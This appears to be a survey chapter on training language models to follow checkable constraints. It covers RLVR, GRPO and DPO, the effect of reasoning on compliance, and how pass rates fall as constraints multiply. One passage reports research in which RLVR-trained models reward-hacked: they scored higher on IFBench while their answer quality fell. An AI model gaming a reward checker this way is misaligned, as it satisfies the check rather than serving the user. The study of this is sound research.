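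This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds before training, and it usually does. Peng and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per IFEval prompt from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was more than 20 points higher than the share that passed on a single attempt. They interpreted this gap as untapped potential, and RLVR may mostly make the model more reliable at something it can already do. But some of the extra passes are luck, because 64 answers of varying length will sometimes include one that meets a word limit by chance.

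The first version of RLVR improved compliance much less. *Tulu 3* describes training on roughly 30,000 mathematics and constraint prompts, with an older algorithm and a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 82.4 for the 8B model and from 82.6 to 83.2 for the 70B model. The 8B gain was modest partly because the developers released a checkpoint that balanced IFEval against other tests. Some 8B runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on those other tests.

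### DPO against GRPO

Checking programs can also supply the pairs of answers that DPO needs, and DPO is simpler to run than GRPO, so Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts. They wrote prompts with up to five constraints and collected answers from five models. For each prompt, they paired an answer that met every constraint with one that did not, which left 31,751 prompts. They then trained Tülu 3 8B with each method, starting from two checkpoints.

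| Starting checkpoint | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

On IFEval, GRPO leads by 9 to 10 points, or about 50 prompts. On IFBench, it leads by 1.3 points when training starts from the DPO checkpoint, or four prompts out of 300. Each IFBench score has a sampling error of about 5 points either way, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer GRPO for constraint types that the model hasn't trained on.

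The same algorithm, starting from the same checkpoint, reached 44.6 on IFBench in the main experiment. The training data probably explains much of the difference. DPO needs a correct answer for each prompt, so the comparison left out every prompt that all five models had failed. Of the prompts that models answered perfectly, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO can also learn from harder prompts, but this comparison included few of them.

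Other experiments confirm that DPO is unreliable for improving compliance. Guo and colleagues ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B using 64 of its own answers per prompt, and its IFEval score fell from 72.64% to 71.53%. Training the model to imitate only the passing answers gave 72.09%, and eight rounds of DPO with fresh answers left the score at 72.64%. They blame a shortage of usable data, because only about a fifth of the prompts produced both a passing and a failing answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO with their all-or-nothing reward also needs both kinds of answer to the same prompt.

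*Olmo 3* shows a similar pattern in two reasoning models. The reinforcement learning in this table covers mathematics, code and chat as well as constraints.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
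| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

DPO lowered all four scores slightly, and RLVR more than made up for it. Extending the 32B model's RLVR run from 750 to 2,300 updates added another 20.5 points on IFBench. Scores were still rising when the developers ran out of computing budget and stopped. DPO's effect probably depends on what the preference pairs contain. It helped with following constraints in Tülu 3, but with other skills, such as competition mathematics, in Olmo 3.

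### More constraints per prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Models trained with up to five or six constraints did better on both benchmarks than models trained with up to three. This is a little surprising, because IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. One possible reason is that a model soon learns to handle prompts with a single constraint but still makes mistakes on prompts with several, so those prompts remain useful for training.

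Other recipes also use many constraints. Peng and colleagues' training prompts have 6.2 constraints on average. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon post-trained an open-weight base model, uses between two and six.

Harder prompts can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because it learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero. Very easy prompts also cause this often. When a model passes a prompt 98% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will pass about 72% of the time.

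Very hard prompts do the same if the reward is all-or-nothing. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of six constraints. Only one answer in 64 will meet all six, so about 78% of groups will contain no passing answer. Rewarding each constraint separately, as Pyatkin and colleagues do, avoids most of these ties, but the model then also earns reward for an answer that breaks one of the user's requirements.

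Chang and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing reward and changed which prompts they trained on instead. They removed prompts that the model passed in at least seven of eight attempts and prompts that a teacher model failed in all four of its attempts. They then added 13,000 multi-turn conversations to the remaining 14,000 single requests with checkable constraints. After 90 updates, the model's score had risen from 90.5 to 94.5 on IFEval and from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of removing prompts that were too hard. Their 7B model scored 83.73% on IFEval with this filter and 79.11% without it.

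Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) changed the GRPO algorithm in *MDP-GRPO*. They point out that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can exaggerate small differences between answers. If one of eight answers meets all five constraints and the other seven meet four, the best answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the other seven had met none.

Their method has three main parts. It samples answers with different amounts of randomness, so they are less likely to get the same score. It adds a second advantage that does not depend on the group, 2√*C* × (*r* − 0.5), where *C* is the number of constraints and *r* is the share that the answer meets. If every answer meets four constraints out of five, the model still gets a positive signal. The method also caps both advantages and makes the penalty for a bad answer larger than the reward for an answer that is good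 by the same amount.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO. Training on 3,000 prompts with it raised Gemma 2 2B's prompt-level IFEval score from 45.1% to 62.4%, and the full method reached 64.1%. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 46.8% to 58.5% with ordinary GRPO and to 59.8% with the full method. The full method's extra gains amount to nine and seven prompts, respectively, which could be noise. The method's changes to GRPO may help more on difficult prompts. On a separate test, one version of the method met every constraint in about 20% of prompts with five constraints, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO.

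### Training against size

Targeted training can make up for a large difference in size on IFEval. With only 3,625 training prompts, Guo and colleagues' IFDecorator method brought Qwen2.5-7B almost level with the original 72B model.

RLVR had an even larger effect on Tülu 3. The 8B model reached 92.2, while the institute's own 70B version scored 83.2. RLVR raised the 8B model's log-odds by about 1.0 over its DPO checkpoint. Qwen2.5 gained 0.23 in log-odds for each doubling in size between 7B and 72B, so at that rate a model would have to be about 20 times larger to improve as much. This comparison is rough because the model families differ, and the metrics probably do too.

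Amazon's results allow a cleaner comparison. Three organisations have each post-trained the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues tested all three models in the same way.

| Model built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base | IFEval, prompt-level strict | IFBench, prompt-level strict |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's version | 83.0 | 33.6 |
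| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 |

These models have the same size and pretraining, so the 16-point spread on IFEval and the 48-point spread on IFBench come from post-training. For comparison, Qwen2.5 gained 12.9 points on IFEval between 7B and 72B. Part of Rufus-Air's lead came before it was trained on constraints. After SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding, it already scored 90.5 on IFEval and 63.8 on IFBench.

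### A general gain or training for the test?

The 7B model that roughly matched the 72B model on IFEval still trailed it on FollowBench, which Guo and colleagues also used. FollowBench includes constraints on style and situation that need an LLM judge. Training raised the 7B model's score there from 52.0% to 56.1%, while the 72B model scored 63.9%. Training closed 97% of the gap on IFEval but only about a third of it on FollowBench, so much of the IFEval gain was specific to the kind of constraint that IFEval tests.

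This is expected, since most of these recipes train on IFEval's own constraint types or similar ones. The developers use different prompts from the test's and often screen their training data for overlap with it, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense, but the model still gets thousands of chances to practise the exact skills the test measures. The rise on IFBench shows that some of the benefit extends to other types of checkable constraints.

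The evidence is weaker for instructions that a program can't check. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the training data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9. But the trained models did better than the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that grade answers against broader lists of requirements, and the quality of their IFBench answers fell.

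Peng and colleagues had better results with a broader reward. In their method, VerIF, a program checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges everything else, such as style. The reward is the average of the two scores. Applied to Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint without any DPO, VerIF raised the strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%, above the released Tülu 3's 79.7%. It also helped in settings missing from the training data. On SysBench, which tests whether models obey system messages, the score rose from 33.2% to 54.7%.

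Four of these studies used FollowBench, so their results can be set side by side. The scores are prompt-level, except those from Peng and colleagues, which are constraint-level. The rows for Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues show ordinary GRPO.

| Study | Model | Source of the reward | FollowBench before (%) | FollowBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | Programs | 53.8 | 48.1 |
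| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Programs | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Programs | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Programs | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Programs and LLM judge | 52.0 | 56.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Programs and LLM judge | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Programs and LLM judge | 62.6 | 66.8 |
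| Peng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Programs and LLM judge | 62.0 | 68.6 |

Models trained on program checks alone stayed level or got worse, while models whose reward included a judge improved. The models in the first group are also smaller, so the difference may not come from the reward alone. But Peng and colleagues tested the reward separately, and performance dropped notably when they used only programs or only the judge.

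Training can also produce broader gains without a judge. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' full method, which used only program checks, raised Gemma 2 2B to 57.4% on FollowBench but did not improve Llama 3.2 3B. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for answers that would also be plausible replies to the request without its constraints. Their models beat the untrained versions in 40 of the 45 comparisons.

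In the most extreme case of narrow training, Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR on constraints directly to the base model of Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model scored 87.8 on IFEval, higher than the released Tülu 3 8B. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 15.3, while Tülu 3 scored 87.6.

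## Does training a model to reason help or hurt compliance?

Training a model on mathematics alone can leave it poor at following constraints. Developers usually use mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check, to teach reasoning models to write long chains of thought. Several early reasoning models scored far below ordinary models on IFEval. Newer ones, whose training also covers constraints, mostly do not score so low, although reasoning still changes which constraints a model meets.

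### Was the checker reading the chain of thought?

*RedStar* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the widest gaps. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 80.2% on prompt-level strict accuracy, while the November 2024 preview of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size and also from Alibaba, scored 41.4%. The paper's own reasoning model, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 20,000 chains of thought for mathematics and programming, scored 55.5%.

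The paper does not say whether the checker was given only the final answer or the chain of thought too. If it was given both, many prompts became almost impossible to pass, because a few hundred words of thinking would exceed a 100-word limit and break a ban on commas or lowercase letters. On a test of long writing in the same paper, QwQ's responses averaged 2,312 words and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's averaged 1,023. This is some evidence that the chain of thought was included, but a reasoning model may also simply write longer answers.

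Reasoning models rarely follow constraints on their chains of thought. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 science, mathematics and common-sense questions, each with one of six constraints. One version of the prompt applied the constraint to the chain of thought. The other told the model to write out its reasoning in the main response and applied the constraint there. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of chains of thought and 57.3% of main responses. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, complied in 25.0% and 78.7%.

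No model produced a chain of thought in valid JSON or entirely in capitals, though DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The failures seem to be partly due to training. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%. Another 715 examples raised compliance to 44%, but the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 77% to 68%.

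So a checker applied to QwQ's chain of thought would have failed many good answers. When Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored only the final answers in *When Thinking Fails*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, with 83.3% against 85.2% on constraint-level loose accuracy. Scoring could therefore explain much of QwQ's 39-point deficit, but measuring how much would require a new run with the chain of thought removed.

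Training probably explains some of it too. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared three reasoning models with the ordinary models that other developers had trained them from.

| Ordinary model | IFEval, prompt-level strict (%) | Reasoning model trained from it | IFEval, prompt-level strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
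| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

The s1-32B model has the same starting point as the model Xu and colleagues trained, and ended up within 3 points of it.

### Constraints on mathematics problems

IFEval's prompts are mostly writing tasks, so a model trained on mathematics might do badly because the tasks are unfamiliar. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues built MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems. It has 15 types of constraint, most of them close to IFEval's, and 420 problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. The problems are split evenly between those with one, two and three constraints.

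None of the 23 reasoning models tested did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of problems. Within the Qwen3 family, compliance did not rise steadily with size.

| Qwen3 model | Prompt-level accuracy (%) | Constraint-level accuracy (%) | Problems solved without constraints (%) | Problems solved with constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.86 | 50.44 | 40.95 | 32.14 |
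| 1.7B | 30.24 | 50.24 | 62.38 | 51.19 |
| 4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| 8B | 37.86 | 57.34 | 69.52 | 66.43 |
| 14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
| 32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 72.62 | 70.00 |

With 420 problems, each prompt-level score has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points either way, so the dips at 8B and 32B could be partly chance. The last two columns suggest that there may also be a trade-off between following the constraints and answering correctly. Adding constraints lowered the share of correct answers by 10 points for the 4B model and 7 for the 14B, but by only about 3 for each of the 8B and 32B models, which complied less often.

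Constraints lowered mathematical accuracy for 21 of the 23 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the largest relative loss, falling from 52.86% of problems solved to 31.67%. Some of these losses may come from the grading rather than from worse reasoning. Fu and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that obeys "capital letters only" might be marked wrong for writing X where the reference has x.

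### Longer chains of thought, lower compliance

Fu and colleagues sorted the responses of three models by the length of the chain of thought and found that compliance was lower when the chains were longer. Length may not be the cause, because harder problems call for longer chains and may reduce compliance in other ways. Qwen3-14B complied fully on 71% of the grade-school problems but on only 20% of those from AIME, an American math competition. Some of the longest chains may also have hit the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote an answer.

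Two experiments changed response length directly. The first forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to continue by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning. Constraint-level accuracy on the grade-school problems fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. The second trained the same model further on mathematics with different limits on response length. Prompt-level accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.0% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and fell to 14.3% with a limit of about 8,000. The average score on five mathematics tests was instead higher with the long limit (39.8%) than with the short one (28.7%). The difference in compliance between the two limits is only 20 problems out of 420, so the second result is weaker than the first.

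One explanation is that the constraint has less influence on the answer after a long chain of thought, which may put thousands of words between them. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, and Qwen3-32B's prompt-level accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. The model was evidently able to meet many of the constraints it had been breaking. However, it solved fewer problems with the reminder, 63.8% compared with 70.0%.

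Li and colleagues found something similar inside the models. They measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when it chooses the next one. While writing an answer, models gave less attention to the words that state the constraints if they had reasoned first.

The training data matters too. Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics alone, with no constraints in the prompts. After SFT on another model's chains of thought, the 7B model's prompt-level accuracy on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 7.86%, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning without SFT reduced compliance less, to 10.48%. When it included a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, compliance was 14.52%, close to the starting level. The other three models started at 10% or below, so their compliance had little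 room to fall.

### Switching reasoning on and off

These comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of writing a chain of thought before answering. Some newer models let users turn reasoning off, which separates the two. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning reasoning off in Qwen3 inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the response, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. The weights stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the reasoning.

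In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, with and without built-in thinking, and removed the chain of thought before scoring.

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Prompts that went from fail to pass (%) | Prompts that went from pass to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
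| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1 | 49.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4 | 64.7 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4 | 63.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

Reasoning lowered the score of every Qwen3 model and raised the scores of three Hunyuan models, but all the changes were small. The largest was in Qwen3-1.7B, where about 109 prompts switched between pass and fail, for a net loss of 19. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the net change would be √109, or about 10 prompts, so even this loss is less than two standard errors.

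By contrast, in Alibaba's own tests in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, all eight model sizes scored higher with reasoning on. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This may suit short answers better than long chains of thought. Other researchers use some randomness when they test with reasoning on, as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). If the test settings can change whether reasoning helps or hurts, its overall effect on these models' IFEval scores is probably close to zero.

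Turning off thinking mode also doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models from several companies still write out some reasoning in their answers, and that they do so more on open questions than on true-or-false ones.

### Better at counting, worse at exact form

Reasoning can change many individual results even when its net effect on compliance is near zero. In Senthil Kumar's test, 10 to 24% of prompts changed result when reasoning was switched on. Reasoning helped with five types of constraint that require counting or planning across the whole response, such as the number of words, the frequency of a letter or the number of placeholders. It hurt compliance with nine types that a single slip can violate, such as using no commas, writing only in lowercase, ending with an exact phrase or repeating the request word for word. Its effect on the other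 11 types had no stable direction.

The groups were based on Qwen3's results, so Qwen3 fits them, as expected. Hunyuan is a fairer test because its results weren't used to form the groups. With reasoning on, all four Hunyuan models improved on the first group by 11 to 20 points and got worse on the second by 5 to 10 points.

Reasoning hurts compliance partly by making answers longer. Qwen3's final answers were on average 11 to 67 words longer after reasoning, depending on the model, and every extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered compliance with the exact-form constraints by 8.5 points. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the drop was about 2 points. The 2-point figure probably understates the harm, because the comparison leaves out the answers that reasoning changed most.

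Senthil Kumar also looked for where the two modes diverge. For each constraint whose result changed, the experiment copied the model's internal activity while it read the prompt, one component at a time, from the mode that passed into the mode that failed. At least one copy repaired the failure in 52% of the exact-form cases and 31% of the counting and planning cases. So some of the damage to exact form seems to begin before the model writes anything, while the help with counting seems to depend more on the written reasoning.

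Li and colleagues studied a cruder form of reasoning, in which the prompt tells the model to think step by step. This lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of the 14 models they tested. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%. They read the responses by hand and found that reasoning helped with structure and rare letters. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be in another language. Li and colleagues list putting quotation marks around the whole response among the things that reasoning improves, but Senthil Kumar found that reasoning made models worse at it.

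What a model reasons about also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues had models review and correct their reasoning and draft answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 74.3%. All four Llama models still did worse than they had without reasoning, so a model may need to be good at spotting its own mistakes for this to help.

### RLVR with a reasoning template

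If a model learns to reason by practising on constraints, its reasoning might help it comply. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR on constraints to both base models and post-trained models, and compared the results. The base models were trained with a template that told them to think before answering, while the post-trained models used their normal chat templates.

| Model family | IFEval, from base with reasoning | IFEval, from post-trained | IFBench, from base with reasoning | IFBench, from post-trained |
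|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The models that learned to reason did slightly worse on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, but better on IFBench, whose types were not. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models generalise to new constraints.

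The experiment can't establish that reasoning itself raised the IFBench scores, because the reasoning models' training differed in other ways. They could write up to 10,240 tokens per response during training, compared with the standard 2,048. They also trained without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and they had not been through SFT or DPO. Any of these differences could have raised the scores. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since IFBench has only 300 prompts. The 9.5-point gain for Llama is a little over two standard errors, the 7.8-point gain for Qwen is just under two, and the 2-point gain for OLMo could easily be chance.

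The detailed results fit the idea that reasoning helps with planning. On IFBench's sentence constraints, such as making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last, the Qwen2.5 model trained from a base model scored 71.1%, while the post-trained Llama-based model scored 36.7% after the same kind of training. But the two models come from different families, and the Qwen model was hardly usable as an assistant. It scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which has an LLM judge compare answers to ordinary requests, while the Llama-based model scored 21.3.

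### Do current models still pay for reasoning?

The losses of 10 to 40 points come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and the best-documented cases involve training on mathematics or programming with few or no constraints. Developers soon added instruction following to the training. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ-32B is an efficient reasoning model* reports that the March 2025 version of QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning first on mathematics and programming, then on general abilities, including instruction following. Alibaba Cloud lists better instruction following among the results.

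Reasoning models that are also trained on constraints now score at least as high as ordinary models. The Allen Institute's 32B reasoning model scored 5 points higher than its ordinary counterpart on IFEval, and the Gemma 4 models come close to the maximum score with reasoning on. These results make it unlikely that reasoning generally reduces compliance by much.

Reasoning could still carry a smaller penalty on exact form, because the tests that would reveal it cover only 2025 models. Those tests compare the same model with reasoning on and off and report results for each type of constraint. On other kinds of instruction, reasoning tends to help. It helped Qwen3 models follow the unconventional requests in *Inverse IFEval*, perhaps because it let them identify the unusual request before defaulting to a typical response. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did best when it always reasoned. When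 it could choose whether to reason, it scored lower on the Chinese version than with no reasoning.

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tests two models from the 2026 generation, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, on a range of conversation benchmarks with reasoning on and off. Both models scored higher on most of the benchmarks when reasoning was on, but Gemma wrote 3.7 times as many tokens and Qwen 5.5 times as many.

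## Which constraints stay hard, and what happens when many apply at once?

Even when a prompt contains only one checkable constraint, language models meet some kinds almost every time and others less than a quarter of the time. As constraints are added, the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly, both because missing one fails the whole prompt and because models become less reliable on each constraint.

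### Easy and hard constraints

The difficult constraints of 2024 mostly involved counting. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on constraints taken from IFEval. It always added a title when asked, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time and got the count of a specific character right 62% of the time. Pyatkin and colleagues report much lower scores for an 8B model on IFBench's less familiar constraints. The model, the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3, scored 35.2% on format constraints, 13.3% on sentence constraints and 7.0% on word constraints.

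Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports results for 15 mostly newer models and 36 types of constraint. Each prompt asks for a short piece of writing with one to 12 constraints. The table shows how often the models met some of these constraints, both when each was the only one in the prompt and across all the prompts.

| Constraint | Met when alone (%) | Met across all prompts (%) |
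|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Include a bullet list of a set length | 99 | 67 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Start the sentences in alphabetical order | 91 | 44 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |
| Never use the same word twice | 47 | 28 |
| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences' last words | 39 | 20 |
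| Make the word count divisible by a given number | 24 | 22 |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22 | 13 |

A model can meet most of the easy constraints with one decision, such as opening a bullet list or leaving out a word. Counting a handful of sentences is also easy if nothing else interferes. The hardest constraints depend on every word or even every letter in the text. Exact character counts are especially hard, and Grok 4.1 never hit one, even with no other constraint to follow.

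### Why counting is hard

A language model reads and writes tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them. It can reliably avoid the letter "k" only if it has learned from its training data which tokens contain one. The number of tokens per word also varies, so 50 words might take 60 tokens in one text and 75 in another.

The model also writes from left to right and cannot go back to correct its answer. To produce exactly 50 words, it must keep a running count and end the last sentence on the fiftieth word. If the text has to state its own word count, the model must write that number before the text is finished. A chain of thought lets it draft and count before answering, which fits Senthil Kumar's finding that reasoning helps with counting.

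Many failures are near misses. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so a 48-word text earns about 0.96 when the target is 50 words. For the ban on repeating a word, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of responses passed. The models evidently applied the rule most of the time. When a constraint had a large gap between its partial score and its pass rate, compliance with it also tended to fall more as other constraints were added.

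Models differ widely in how well they avoid a forbidden letter. GPT-5.5 used the letter in the body of eight responses, while Llama 3.1 405B did so in 511. Across all models, the first violation came in the first fifth of the response in 71% of such failures. Vasileva infers from this that models either use the letter almost at once or avoid it throughout. But the banned letters are fairly common, so a model that ignored the rule would also break it within a few words.

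### The arithmetic of many constraints

Suppose a model meets one constraint with probability *p*₁, another with probability *p*₂, and so on. If its failures are independent, the probability that it meets all *n* of them is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If every constraint has the same probability *p*, this becomes *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly even when *p* is high.

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
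|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A model that meets 95% of constraints will therefore pass about 60% of prompts with ten constraints. Meeting 99% of constraints, only 4 points more, raises the pass rate by 30 points, to about 90%.

Counting a response as correct only if it meets every constraint can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. If five successive models met 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99% of individual constraints, and failures were independent, they would score about 11%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 90% on prompts with ten constraints. Someone who saw only the second set of scores might conclude that the last two models had acquired a new ability, although each model was only slightly more reliable than the one before.

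The number of constraints a model can handle is just as sensitive to its pass rate on each constraint. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time passes at least half of its prompts when they contain up to six constraints. At 95% the limit is 13, and at 99% it is 68. Whether "models can follow about six instructions" is true therefore depends heavily on which instructions they are given.

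Averages can also mislead, because one hard constraint lowers the pass rate more than several slightly unreliable ones with the same average. If a model always meets nine constraints and meets the tenth half the time, its average is 95%, but it meets all ten on only 50% of prompts. If it met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten on about 60%.

### Up to ten constraints

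IFEval is a poor test of this arithmetic because its prompts have at most three constraints, and the prompts with three use different writing tasks from the prompts with one. Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval to separate the number of constraints from the task. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and made ten versions of each, with one to ten compatible constraints, for a total of 2,160 prompts. They kept 15 constraint types, after dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely met.

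All ten tested models did worse as constraints were added. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. In its chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 often went through the constraints one by one before planning its answer.

An LLM judge would have missed much of the decline. When programs checked the responses, prompt-level accuracy fell 36 points, from 57.4% with five constraints to 21.3% with ten. When GPT-4o graded them, accuracy fell 16 points, from 81.5% to 65.7%. A judge that overlooks some violations has more chances to overlook one when there are more constraints to check.

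Harada and colleagues also tested whether multiplying the success rates of individual constraints predicts the results. When they used each constraint's success rate from prompts where it appeared alone, their predictions for prompts with ten constraints were wrong by an average of 34 points. The average error fell to 2 points when they instead used each constraint's success rate from prompts that also contained nine others.

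Models follow each constraint less reliably when it is combined with others. The rate at which they satisfy all the constraints is then close to the product of these reduced rates, as it would be if the failures were independent.

Their second benchmark, StyleMBPP, has an extreme example of the first effect. It asks for short Python programs that follow up to six style rules. When a limit on line length was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With all six rules, Gemini followed the limit 20% of the time and Claude 2%. Another rule requires the code to include the MIT License notice, and long lines in that notice may cause the failures. The programs worked about as often with six rules as with one.

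### Up to 500 constraints

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given keywords. Kutomanov summarises the results in *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Even the best model included only 68% of the keywords when there were 500. Some reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When there were many keywords, most errors were omissions.

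These scores count each constraint separately. A model that includes 68% of 500 keywords leaves out 160 of them. To include all 500 in half of its reports, it would need to include each keyword 99.86% of the time, assuming that keywords are missed independently.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) counted perfect responses instead. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules always applied: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each figure in the table comes from 160 essays.

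| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
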